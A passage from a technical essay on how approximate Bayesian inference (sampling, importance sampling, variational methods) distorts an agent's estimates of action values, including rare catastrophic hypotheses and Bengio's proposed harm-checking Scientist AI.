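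People also use the procedure with samples that are much too small for the guarantee. In one problem, Khalid and Sturt choose five products from more than 3,000, using the preferences of just over 300 customers. There are about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible selections, and for 300 customers the formula guarantees only that no estimate is off by more than 26% of the revenue range. The actual errors may be much smaller, partly because selections that share products tend to have similar errors. Khalid and Sturt's algorithm cuts the time needed to find the best selection for these customers from six minutes to about 18 seconds, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error.

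The guarantee also depends on three conditions:

- The hypotheses must be independent draws from the exact posterior. Many practical samplers produce hypotheses that depend on one another, so that N of them carry less information than N independent ones. If the sampler draws from the wrong distribution, part of the error will remain no matter how large N is.
- Utility must be bounded, and the bound matters a great deal because N grows with R². Rare hypotheses with enormous stakes can make the required sample impractically large.
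- N must actually reach the required size, which means that designers need some idea of how many actions the search could choose from.

### Infinitely many policies

An agent that acts over time chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. If a policy has continuously adjustable numerical settings, there are infinitely many policies, and ln|A| is infinite. One solution is to count only the policies a computer can store, which are finite in number because each setting has finitely many bits. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights takes 16 million bits to describe, so about 55 billion samples would be enough for every possible setting of its weights at the accuracy used above.

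*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 2000) gets a better answer by measuring how differently the policies can behave. It assumes that the agent has a correct simulator and can supply the simulator's random numbers itself. The agent draws m scenarios in advance, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers. It then runs every policy on the same scenarios and chooses the one with the highest average reward. Because the scenarios are fixed, a policy always gets the same score, so any standard optimization method can do the search.

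For policies that choose between two actions, Ng and Jordan measure the variety of a class by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. They show that the estimates for all policies can be made accurate to within ε at once with a number of scenarios polynomial in d, 1/ε and the length of time that matters. This number does not depend on how many states the environment has. The highest-scoring policy is then within 2ε of the best in the class, the same factor of two as before.

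With infinitely many actions, a simple class of policies is no longer enough. Ng and Jordan show this with an example in which each policy always takes the same action, and each action leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The simulator draws a random number p between 0 and 1, and an action leads to −1 when p falls in that action's losing set. Each losing set consists of finitely many intervals with a total length of one half, and every such set with rational endpoints belongs to some action. However many values of p are sampled, some losing set contains none of them. The corresponding action then scores 1 on every scenario, although its exact value is 0.

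The problem disappears if the simulator gives all actions the same losing set, say p ≤ 0.5, because they then all have the same error and a search can't exploit differences between them. In general, Ng and Jordan require that the possible outcomes depend on states and random numbers in a smooth and not too complicated way. Their result therefore depends on how the program uses its random numbers as well as on the probabilities in its model. In a test on a small grid with 65,536 policies, they scrambled the random numbers separately for each state and action. This left the probabilities unchanged but led to slightly worse choices.

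Their second test suggests that a search may need far fewer scenarios than the theory requires. They used 30 scenarios to tune the 30 weights of a policy for riding a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometer away. They repeated this ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest of the 500 rides was about 1.07 km, while policies from earlier work had taken about 7 km. But the search used gradient ascent on a small set of smooth policies, so it was unlikely to find the kind of action in the counterexample.

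### Searches that reuse too few samples

The number of actions the agent has tested can replace |A| in the formula if the agent listed those actions before it drew the hypotheses. This substitution is not valid when the agent uses earlier scores to decide what to test next, because the later actions then depend on the sample.

Suppose a plan has 1,000 optional parts, and each part adds +1 or −1 to its utility at random across hypotheses, so every plan has an expected utility of exactly 0. The agent draws 100 hypotheses, tests each part on them, and builds a plan from the parts with a positive average. It will keep slightly under half of the parts, and their small positive errors will add up to make the plan look worth about 40. If the agent had instead fixed 1,000 plans of 500 parts each in advance, the best of them would have looked worth only about 7. Both searches run roughly 1,000 tests,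 but the first in effect selects from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans.

Blum and Hardt use a similar trick to attack a competition leaderboard. The organizer keeps n correct yes-or-no answers secret and tells entrants what share of them each submission gets right. An entrant submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Blum and Hardt prove that the combined list scores above 50% by an amount of order √(k/n), although it does no better than chance on new questions. With 4,000 secret answers and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would get about 52.6% right, and the majority vote about 61%.

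*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same contrast in terms of sample size. A sample size proportional to log m is enough to estimate m averages that an analyst has fixed in advance. If the analyst chooses them adaptively and receives plain sample averages as answers, the required sample size can grow in proportion to m. One round of adaptation can cause this, as with the plan made of 1,000 parts.

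The guarantee for all available actions still holds despite these results. With 3.5 million hypotheses, there is a 99% chance that the agent draws a sample on which the estimates for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans are accurate to within 1% of the utility range. On such a sample, no sequence of tests can lead to an action with a larger error, because no plan has one. In the example, the agent would overestimate its plan by about 0.2 instead of 40. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that if a sample is large enough to give accurate estimates for every function in a class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses among them adaptively.

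If the agent can't draw such a sample, it can limit how much information the search gets from the one it has. If that information fits into k bits, then for any fixed setting of its other inputs, the search can end up with at most 2ᵏ different actions, and the union bound needs to cover only these. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues proves this in a general form. For example, a search might test a million plans in turn, use the sample only to check whether each one beats the current best, and stop after 20 improvements. A list of the improvements takes at most 400 bits, so at the accuracy used above, 1.4 million hypotheses are enough, even if the number of available plans is infinite.

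Blum and Hardt apply this idea to leaderboards. Their Ladder algorithm reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of the square root. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, uses two samples, one that the analyst can access freely and one that is hidden. It compares averages on the two samples and reveals the hidden sample's average, with added noise, only when they disagree. It can accurately answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the hidden sample, provided disagreements are not too frequent.

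Reuse does not always do much damage in practice. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a competition on predicting photo quality. They suggest that people who check only whether a new submission scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. A program that searches for the highest score by any available route does not limit itself to that check unless its designers program it to.

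### Checking the winner on fresh samples

Estimating the chosen action's value, V(â), takes far fewer samples if we draw new hypotheses after the search and average the action's utility over them. The new hypotheses did not influence the choice, so this average is an unbiased estimate of V(â). Only one action needs an accurate estimate, so 26,500 new hypotheses are enough for the accuracy in the table, whether the search covered a million actions or 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

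The difference between the original estimate and the fresh one also indicates how much the agent may have lost. Ma, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* that optimizing over a sample gives a statistical upper bound on the best achievable value, while sampling with a fixed candidate gives a lower bound. On average, the difference is therefore at least as large as the regret. For the planner with ten hypotheses, the difference averages 1.6 and the regret averages 1.0. For the million worthless actions, the difference is about 0.48 although the regret is zero, so a large difference doesn't prove that the agent missed anything.

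Statisticians usually hold back part of their data for such a check, which leaves less for making the decision. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) describes standard remedies such as cross-validation, which repeats the optimization several times and leaves out a different part of the data each time. With only a few repetitions, cross-validation tends to make decisions look worse than they are, because each is based on less data. Leaving out one data point at a time, however, requires as many optimizations as there are data points. The paper proposes a formula that estimates the bias from a single optimization, but it requires detailed knowledge of the objective and the decision rule. An agent that can sample from its posterior has an easier option, because it can draw new hypotheses whenever it has the computing time.

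A fresh estimate corrects the agent's expectation but doesn't improve its choice. Suppose one of the million actions has an exact value of 0.3 and the rest are still worth 0. With 100 hypotheses, a worthless action will have the highest average more than nine times out of ten. The agent can learn from a fresh sample that this action is worthless, but not which action it should have chosen. About 1,800 worthless actions have averages of at least 0.3, and the good action reaches that level only about half of the time. To find the good action, the agent has to retest many runners-up or start over with a larger sample.

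Testing the runners-up one after another brings back the original problem. Suppose the agent gives each candidate 100 fresh hypotheses and accepts the first one whose new average is at least 0.3. A worthless action has only a 0.18% chance of passing, but if the agent tests 1,000 worthless actions, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%. Fresh hypotheses keep the search from adapting to a particular sample, but the agent is still selecting among the results, which inflates the average of the action that passes. The agent can allow for this by replacing |A| in the formula with the largest number of candidates it is prepared to test. If it only wants to know what the accepted action is worth, it can draw another fresh sample of hypotheses after accepting it and report the new average, whatever it is.

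## What happens when the approximation misses a rare but decisive hypothesis?

Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000. Some action gains 1 under every other hypothesis and loses a million under this one, so its exact value is 0.9999 − 100, or about −99. An agent that draws 1,000 hypotheses from the exact posterior will miss the bad one about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), and will then estimate the action's value as +1. If the bad hypothesis comes up once, the estimate will be about −999. These estimates are right on average, but no sample of this size can produce an estimate near −99.

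Nothing in the sample reveals the problem either. All 1,000 draws give +1, so their standard error is zero. Fresh samples work well against ordinary sampling noise, but another 1,000 draws will also miss the bad hypothesis about 90% of the time.

### Why a search ends up at such actions

The agent could add a precaution that lowers the payoff by 0.1 under every hypothesis and prevents the loss of a million. The action's exact value would then be 0.9. But if the sample doesn't include the bad hypothesis, the action scores 0.9 with the precaution and 1.0 without it, because every draw includes the 0.1 reduction and none shows the benefit. An optimizer will therefore drop this precaution and any other against something absent from its sample.

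Having more actions to choose from makes this worse. Suppose the agent has one safe action worth 0.9 and 1,000 risky ones, each with its own bad hypothesis of probability 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 hypotheses will expose about 95 of the risky actions. The other 905 or so will all have the same estimated value, higher than the safe action's, and the agent will pick one of them. It therefore goes wrong practically every time, compared with 90% of the time when there was only one risky action. It would need about 46,000 draws for a 99% chance of exposing one particular risky action, and about 115,000 for a 99% chance of exposing all of them.

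Missing a hypothesis can also cause the agent to overlook a benefit. Suppose an action gains a million under a hypothesis with probability 1 in 10,000 and loses 1 under every other hypothesis. The action's expected value is about 99, but the agent will usually pass it over.

### How high the stakes have to be

Let m be the total posterior probability of the missed hypotheses, and suppose that the approximation gets the remaining ones in the right proportions. Then V̂(a) is the action's average utility over the hypotheses that remain. If W(a) is its average utility over the missed ones,

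V(a) = (1 − m)·V̂(a) + m·W(a), and so e(a) = m·[V̂(a) − W(a)].

If all utilities lie within a range of width R, no error can exceed mR in size. Regret has the same limit:

V(a*) − V(â) = (1 − m)·[V̂(a*) − V̂(â)] + m·[W(a*) − W(â)] ≤ mR,

because the first bracket is never positive. This is a uniform error bound.

In the central example, m is 0.0001 and R is about a million, so the limit is 100, and the error on the risky action reaches that limit. If utilities ran from 0 to 10 instead, the agent could lose at most 0.001 by missing the same hypothesis. The agent can lose an amount of order 1 only if the stakes are of order 1/m. For example, missing a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion is harmless unless some action puts about a billion at stake.

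However, m is the total probability of all the missed hypotheses. If the approximation misses a thousand hypotheses that each have probability 1 in 10,000, then m = 0.1, and a range of 10 is enough for a loss of 1.

### Three ways to miss a hypothesis

The simplest cause of a miss is too few independent draws. N draws all miss a hypothesis of probability p with probability about e^(−pN), so N must be several times 1/p to make a miss unlikely. With stakes this high, the sample-count formula would require about 2.6 trillion draws to bring the error on the risky action below 1 with 99% confidence.

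Many programs can't draw independently from a complicated posterior, so they use a Markov chain instead. The chain makes a small random change to its current hypothesis, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that ensures it visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability in the long run. But if very improbable hypotheses separate regions of the posterior, the chain can take a very long time to reach those proportions. Suppose the bad hypothesis is a cluster of similar ones with a total posterior probability of 1 in 10,000, and the chain stays there for 1,000 steps on average each time it arrives. It would then arrive only about once in ten million steps, while independent draws would hit the cluster about once in 10,000.

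*Overlap, Not Moments* (2026) tests a chain on a distribution with two regions that each hold half of the probability. In the slowest version, the chain switches regions with probability 0.0002 per step, so a run of 8,000 steps has about a 20% chance of never leaving the region where it started. It would then miss half of the posterior, even though the chain's long-run distribution is exactly right. The paper also simulates a sampler that draws from both regions in the wrong proportions, with up to 90% of its draws from one region. Its estimates were off by 2.4 to 9.7 times their standard errors.

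Importance sampling draws hypotheses from an easier distribution g, the proposal, and corrects for the difference from the posterior p with weights:

V̂(a) = Σ r(θᵢ)·U(a, θᵢ) / Σ r(θᵢ), where r(θ) = p(θ)/g(θ).

If g gives part of the posterior too little probability, draws from that part are rare and get huge weights, and the variance of the weights can be infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) shows this with two exponential distributions, a target with mean 1 and a proposal with mean 1/3. (The paper calls these numbers rates, but the variance is infinite only if they are means.) Both distributions look ordinary, but the estimates still make big jumps after 100,000 draws. The region beyond 5 holds 0.7% of the target, and the chance that even one of 100,000 draws lands there is only about 3%. If one does, its weight is so large that all the estimates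 move towards the actions' utilities under that single hypothesis.

To detect this problem, Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The distribution's shape parameter k indicates how heavy the tail is.

| Pareto k | Meaning for the estimate |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The weights have finite variance, and the usual error estimates apply |
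| 0.5 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but estimates with smoothed weights are still useful |
| 0.7 to 1 | The mean exists, but convergence is too slow to be practical |
| 1 or more | The weights have no finite mean, and the bias can be large |

Smoothing replaces the largest weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution, which makes estimates more stable but adds some bias. The stability is usually worth the bias, but not if the largest weight belongs to the one hypothesis that gave the agent sufficient reason to stop.

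Vehtari and colleagues recommend also computing k for the weights multiplied by the function being averaged, which here is the utility of a particular action. The weights alone can have an acceptable k even when their products with utilities as large as a million do not. An agent should therefore run this check on the action it is about to choose, since a good k for one action is no evidence about another.

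### The scenario approach

An agent could also require its action to be acceptable under every hypothesis it has sampled, instead of averaging over them. Control engineers do this with the scenario approach. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), for example, a controller must stay within its limits under a set of randomly sampled conditions.

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, ask how often such a decision fails under hypotheses that were not in the sample. The decision x consists of d numbers, and each hypothesis imposes a constraint on it, such as a maximum loss. The program draws N hypotheses and finds the x with the lowest cost that satisfies all N constraints. If v(x) is the probability that x violates the constraint of a new random hypothesis, then on average

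E[v(x)] ≤ d/(N + 1).

We can see why by drawing N + 1 hypotheses and setting one aside at random. The decision based on the other N violates the constraint we set aside only if adding that constraint would change the decision. In a convex problem with d variables, this is true of at most d of the N + 1 constraints, so the chance of having set one of them aside is at most d/(N + 1). With ten variables and 1,000 hypotheses, the decision's average probability of failure is at most 1%.

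Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, give a bound for the individual run:

P(v(x) > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i hypotheses out of N. No better general bound is possible, because some problems attain it exactly. For ten variables and a confidence of 99.999%, it takes 2,942 hypotheses to keep the violation probability below 1%, and 29,513 to keep it below 0.1%.

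The theorem needs the following conditions:

- The allowed decisions form a closed convex set, and so do the decisions that satisfy the constraint of any one hypothesis. The cost is linear (a convex cost can be rewritten to fit).
- The hypotheses are independent draws from the same distribution that defines the violation probability.
- Decisions that satisfy all the sampled constraints exist and form a region with some volume, and exactly one of them is best. Campi and Garatti show how to relax uniqueness with a rule for breaking ties.

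Nothing else about the distribution matters, and the agent doesn't need to know it. This makes the result very general, but it helps little with the central example because the theorem limits the probability of harm and not its size. The risky action does harm with probability 1 in 10,000, so it easily meets a limit of 0.1%, yet it is still worth −99.

Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which a cost x must be at least a million under one hypothesis in a million, and at least zero under all the others. The lowest possible cost is a million if the decision must respect every constraint, but falls to zero if it may ignore slightly more than one hypothesis in a million. They present this as a possible gain in performance, and it often is one. But it also strongly pushes a search for the lowest cost towards decisions that are disastrous under the ignored hypothesis.

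In *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, Kanamori and Takeda (2010) derive a bound on how badly the decision can violate a constraint. Such a bound requires an assumption about the constraints, because the sample alone can't determine it. Even if the loss in the central example were a billion, 90% of samples would look exactly the same as before.

The theorem measures the probability of harm under the same distribution that supplies the draws, which is also a serious limit for approximate inference. If the hypotheses come from a Markov chain stuck in one region, the theorem bounds the probability of harm only within that region. The theorem also requires a convex problem, and a search through a list of separate actions is not convex. For a finite list of |A| actions, however, the chance that any action with a violation probability above ε passes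 all N draws is at most |A|(1 − ε)^N. With a million actions and ε = 1 in 10,000, about 184,000 draws keep this chance below 1%.

### Bengio's three kinds of error

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, proposes to train a neural network that approximates the posterior over hypotheses. The AI would then reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. He divides the network's possible errors into three kinds:

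- Missing modes are hypotheses with high posterior probability that the network treats as implausible.
- Spurious modes are incorrect hypotheses that the network treats as plausible.
- Locally inaccurate probabilities occur when the network has the right hypotheses but gets the numbers slightly wrong.

Bengio considers missing modes by far the most dangerous kind of error, because they can make the AI confidently wrong about harm. A spurious mode may lead the AI to reject a harmless action, but the AI still has the correct hypothesis and can use it to reject harmful actions. Developers can also catch spurious modes by sampling hypotheses from the network and testing them against the data. They can use the training error to estimate how inaccurate the probabilities are, and allow for this with confidence intervals.

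This ranking depends on Bengio's rule for rejecting actions. An agent that maximizes expected utility can lose as much from a spurious hypothesis as from a missed one. If the network assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a false hypothesis under which some action gains a million units of utility, the agent will overestimate that action's expected utility by about 100 units and probably choose it.

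Small errors can also matter when the stakes are high. If the network gives the bad hypothesis in the central example a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the estimate for the risky action is about 0 instead of −99. The probability is off by less than 0.0001, which would hardly show up in an average training error. High stakes also mean that a hypothesis can be decisive without the high posterior probability in Bengio's definition. His rule would allow the risky action if the threshold for plausible harm were 1 in 1,000.

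Missing modes are also the hardest to notice. A network that gives a hypothesis almost no probability will almost never produce it, so developers won't discover what is missing by sampling from the network. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) shows that the usual checks can miss the problem too. In one test, a sampler reproduced one of eight regions of its target and missed the other seven, which held 87% of the probability. Its effective sample size, a common measure of how evenly the importance weights are spread, was still 0.99 out of a possible 1. Xu proves that the score is exactly 1 whenever a sampler matches the target perfectly within some regions and never samples the rest, because all the weights in its samples are then equal. Pareto k, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is, fails for the same reason, since equal weights have no tail.

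Xu suggests looking for the missing regions directly, using a program that starts from many scattered points and climbs to nearby peaks of the target distribution. It estimates the probability around each peak from the peak's height and curvature, then checks whether the sampler ever visits that region. On artificial targets, this found the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% of the computation needed to train the sampler. That is not accurate enough to measure a total missing probability of 1 in 10,000. The list of peaks may still be useful, because the search can find a peak with very little probability if enough starting points lead to it.

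No such search can prove that it has found every region. Xu proves that for any finite number of evaluations, two targets can look practically the same at every evaluated point while almost all of the probability of one lies elsewhere. In one of Xu's tests, the search found only four of eight regions, passed its own reliability check and was off by 0.29.

Bengio likewise wants to draw hypotheses from a separate, more exploratory model, and to train the network on those it had given too little probability. He also wants the AI to check every theory in the scientific literature against the data and keep those that fit. If this worked, the network could miss only theories that people have missed too.

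### Looking for the harm on purpose

Ordinary posterior sampling does not depend on which action the agent is about to take. Bengio proposes sampling instead from P(H | harm, a, c, D), the distribution over hypotheses H given the data D, the context c and the assumption that action a causes harm. In the central example, every draw from this distribution is the bad hypothesis, however improbable it was to begin with.

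These draws by themselves don't tell the agent how likely the harm is. Rainforth, Goliński and colleagues (2020), in *Target–Aware Bayesian Inference*, supply a general method that does. They divide the expected utility into three sums over hypotheses. In each sum, every hypothesis counts in proportion to its prior times its likelihood:

V(a) = (E⁺ − E⁻) / E₂,

where E⁺ adds up the gains, E⁻ adds up the losses, and E₂ adds up the priors times likelihoods alone. The program estimates each sum by importance sampling with its own proposal. The best proposal for E⁻ is proportional to prior × likelihood × loss, so it concentrates on hypotheses that are both plausible and harmful. Rainforth and colleagues prove that with the best proposal for each sum, three draws give the exact answer.

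For the risky action, E⁺ is 0.9999·E₂. The bad hypothesis's prior times its likelihood is E₂/10,000, and its loss is a million, so a single draw of it from the best proposal gives E⁻ = 100·E₂. The estimate is therefore (E⁺ − E⁻)/E₂ = −99.0001, which is exact.

Nobody has the best proposals in practice, but poor ones can be good enough. Suppose the proposal for losses produces the bad hypothesis only 10% of the time and harmless ones otherwise. A sample of 100 draws would miss the bad hypothesis about once in 40,000 tries. It would put the expected loss at 100, give or take 30, so the agent would reject the action. By comparison, an average over 1,000 ordinary posterior draws has a standard error of 316.

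A single set of weighted draws can't do as well, even with the ideal proposal, because the same draws have to be used for both the utilities and the total weight. A formula in the same paper implies that its error with 1,000 draws would be at least about 6. Rainforth and colleagues also tested their method on a function that is zero except in a region with well under 1% of the posterior probability. Its errors were about a hundred times smaller than those of the best possible single set. The method takes up to three times as much computation for the same number of draws per sum. If utility varies little across hypotheses, the method can do worse than a single set, because the single set's errors then largely cancel.

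All this assumes that the proposal distribution for losses can generate the bad hypothesis. Bengio points out that if one network supplies both the general posterior and the distribution given harm, both will miss the same hypotheses. The search for harm therefore needs an independent source of hypotheses, such as the exploratory model or the scientific literature. Once the agent has a candidate, it can compute the prior, likelihood and loss directly, without relying on the network's estimate of how plausible the candidate is.

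The best proposals also differ from action to action. *Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) trains networks to supply all three proposals for a whole family of functions, so a new function doesn't require new training. An agent could use this to look for harm in every action it considers. A plan that takes less computation is to rank actions by ordinary sampling and look for harm only in the leading candidate, moving to the next after each rejection. But with the 1,000 risky actions above, the agent would have to reject about 905 candidates before reaching the safe one.

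## When does a variational approximation give misleading values for actions?

A random sample misses hypotheses by bad luck. Variational inference can leave out half of the posterior while working exactly as intended. It replaces the posterior p with a simpler distribution q, which the agent then treats as the posterior. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a family of simple distributions. The common "mean-field" choice treats all the unknowns as independent of one another, often with a normal distribution for each.
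2. Choose a measure of how far q is from p. The usual one is the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[ln q(θ) − ln p(θ)], where E_q is an average over hypotheses drawn from q. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.
3. Adjust q to reduce the divergence. The program can't compute p(θ), because it would have to divide prior × likelihood by the total Z of these products over all hypotheses. But Z is the same for every q, so the program can instead maximize E_q[ln(prior × likelihood) − ln q(θ)], which equals ln Z − KL(q‖p).
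4. Estimate each action's value as V̂(a) = E_q[U(a, θ)].

Since Z remains unknown, the program can tell that the divergence has fallen, but not how large it still is.

### Dropped modes and understated spread

KL(q‖p) is an average over draws from q, so regions where q has no probability add nothing to it, however probable they are under p. Regions where q has much more probability than p add a lot. Suppose the posterior p has two equally probable modes, each normal with standard deviation 1, with centers 10 apart. If q has to be a single normal distribution, it can match one mode or spread across both.

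| Choice of q | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one cluster | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Wide normal with the posterior's mean and variance | 3.7 | 0.94 |

Variational inference minimizes KL(q‖p), the middle column, so it selects the copy and drops half of the posterior. The opposite direction, KL(p‖q), is lower for the wide distribution, but it is harder to minimize because it is an average over draws from the posterior. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with a range of divergences between these two.

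Even with only one cluster, q tends to be too narrow. Take two unknowns, θ₁ and θ₂, that are normal under the posterior with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The closest mean-field q gives each a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, because a wider q without the correlation would put too much probability on combinations that the posterior almost rules out. An agent has two actions:

| Action | Utility | Exact value | Estimate under q |
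|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 − (θ₁ + θ₂)² | −2.8 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.9 − (θ₁ − θ₂)² | 0.7 | 0.52 |

The two unknowns usually deviate in the same direction, which makes the first action very risky and the second fairly safe. Under q, the two actions are equally risky, so the agent takes the first because its starting value is slightly higher. The overestimation is 3.42 and the regret is 3.5.

*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure in a small regression with two strongly correlated coefficients. The standard mean-field method got their standard deviations wrong by 0.73 in total, although the posterior's standard deviation in its widest direction was only 0.93.

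### More samples from q do not help

These errors are systematic, unlike sampling noise. If the agent evaluates the first action on a million draws from q instead of a thousand, its estimate will still center on 0.62, with less variation.

Checking the top-scoring action on fresh samples from q fails for the same reason. Suppose q gives the village planner the right proportions of timber and flood protection, 2/3 and 1/3, but leaves out the sacred grove. Felling the wood then has an estimated value of 7.33, against 5.67 for thinning. Felling is actually worth 2.6, but fresh draws from q would still give an estimate near 7.33 because they leave out the grove too.

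The agent can sometimes correct the error by using q as a proposal for importance sampling, which reweights the draws towards the posterior. In the regression, Huggins and colleagues also fitted q with a different divergence, which gave a wider approximation. Reweighting reduced the error in that approximation's covariances from 0.72 to 0.11. It didn't correct the q from the standard method, which was too narrow, and it can't recover a region that q never samples.

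### A bound for every action at once

When action values are estimated from a sample, a larger search has more chances to find an action that happened to do well on that sample. Systematic errors in a variational approximation q don't create this problem, because the expectation under q doesn't depend on any sample.

Let TV be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any event. If all utilities lie within a range of width R, no estimate can be off by more than R × TV. Pinsker's inequality limits TV to √(KL/2), so

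|V̂(a) − V(a)| ≤ R√(KL/2) for every action a.

When the KL divergence is 0.02, the error in any action's estimated value is at most 0.1R, and the regret is at most 0.2R. These bounds don't depend on the number of actions, so they hold even for infinitely many.

Divergences in practice are often much larger. Huggins and colleagues write that they can easily range from 1 to nearly 500, based on figures that Baqué, Fleuret and Fua reported in 2017. At KL = 1 the bound allows errors of 0.71R, and from KL = 2 upwards it allows errors of R, the largest error possible for an estimate within the range. Even Bretagnolle and Huber's sharper inequality allows errors of 0.997R at KL = 5.

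Large divergences are common partly because KL adds up over independent parts of a problem. The pair of unknowns above contributes 0.83, so a hundred such independent pairs contribute 83. But if each action's utility depends on only one pair, only that pair's divergence matters, and the bound is 0.64R. A large total divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the action values are bad, but it removes the guarantee for actions whose utilities depend on many pairs at once.

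The bound can also be much too loose. If q leaves out hypotheses with total probability m and is otherwise right, then KL(q‖p) = −ln(1 − m), or roughly m when m is small. For a missed hypothesis with probability 1 in 10,000, Pinsker's inequality gives an error bound of 0.007R, about 70 times the true limit of 0.0001R. Even so, a divergence of 0.0001 looks excellent, yet the catastrophic choice in the earlier example, where the loss is a million, can still occur.

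### Utilities without a limit

When utilities have no upper or lower limit, a small KL divergence guarantees nothing by itself. Huggins and colleagues prove this for two quantities that analysts often report, the mean and the variance:

- The mean of q can be off by any number of the posterior's standard deviations while KL(q‖p) stays below 0.9. Measured in q's own standard deviations, the error can be arbitrarily large with KL below 0.3.
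- The posterior's variance can exceed q's by any factor while KL stays below 0.12. In the example, q is a standard normal distribution and p is a Student t distribution with slightly more than two degrees of freedom.

In the second example, the errors come from the tails of p, where the probability is small but the squared values of the variable are enormous. An agent whose utility falls with the square of some unknown would badly misjudge its risk if it relied on the approximation. None of the errors in these examples come from dropped modes, because all the distributions have a single peak.

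An earlier paper by the same group, *Practical Bounds on the Error of Bayesian Posterior Approximations* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2018), proves that for KL = δ < 1, the squared error of the mean is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the sum of the variances of q and the posterior. The mean is therefore reliable if δ is small and neither variance is large. It also gives an example with KL = 5 in which q and the posterior are both normal and their means differ by more than 148 of q's standard deviations. The posterior's standard deviation is also about 148 times q's, so the mean is off by roughly one posterior standard deviation, and the main failure is that q greatly understates the uncertainty.

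Both papers recommend the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn q into p. If the distance is at most w, and an action's utility changes by at most L when the unknowns move by one unit, then the action's estimate is within Lw of its exact value. This error bound is again uniform over all such actions, and it allows unbounded utilities. But it doesn't help with sudden losses, because L is enormous if utility drops by a million between two neighboring hypotheses.

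The Wasserstein distance is hard to compute, so the 2020 paper derives an upper limit on it from quantities that a program can estimate by sampling from q. In a model of a teaching program's effects at eight schools, where the natural scale is about 10, the limit was 15 and the actual error of the mean was 0.14. The limit was correct, but at about a hundred times the actual error, it was too large to show that the approximation was good. Because the estimate uses samples from q, it is also close to zero when q exactly copies one of two distant clusters and misses the other. Xu found the same problem in other checks.

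### A better-behaved case

Gaussian processes are a popular way to model an unknown function, such as the payoff of each possible setting of a machine. Under the posterior, the function's value at each input has a normal distribution. Exact inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of observations N, so large problems need an approximation. Sparse methods summarize the data with M well-chosen quantities, called inducing variables, which reduces the time to roughly N × M².

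Here a small divergence does protect the means and variances. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, prove that if 2·KL(q‖p) ≤ γ ≤ 1/5, then at every input

- the approximate mean is within √γ exact standard deviations of the exact mean, and
- the approximate variance differs from the exact one by less than a share √(3γ).

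When the KL divergence is 0.02, the approximate mean is within 0.2 standard deviations of the exact mean, and the approximate variance is within 35% of the exact variance. If each action is an input and its utility is the function's value there, the limit on the mean applies to the error in every action's expected utility. The utilities can be unbounded, but the exact and approximate posteriors are both normal at every input, so neither can have heavy tails or separate clusters.

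The agent can also reduce this error by computing more. Burt and colleagues show that, for one common type of smooth function and normally distributed inputs in D dimensions, about (ln N)^D inducing variables are enough to reach any desired accuracy with N observations. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 14 variables for a million observations in one dimension, but 500,000 in five, where the approximation would save little computation.

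### Repeated choice with learning

So far the agent has searched once and then acted, so an error could only reduce the value of that one choice. An agent that acts many times also learns from the results, and its choices determine what it can learn. An error can therefore keep the agent from collecting the observations that would correct it, and the agent then loses value every round.

Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. In each round of Thompson sampling, a simple method for these problems, the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, takes the action that is best under that hypothesis, and updates on the reward. Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always taking the truly best action, including the reward normally lost while learning. With exact inference, regret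 grows at most on the order of √T under standard conditions, so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows.

Phan and colleagues study an agent that draws from an approximation that is always close to its current posterior. They measure closeness with the α-divergence, a family that includes KL(q‖p) at α = 0 and KL(p‖q) at α = 1. However small the error limit, they can construct cases where regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent keeps losing about the same amount per round. This happens in two ways.

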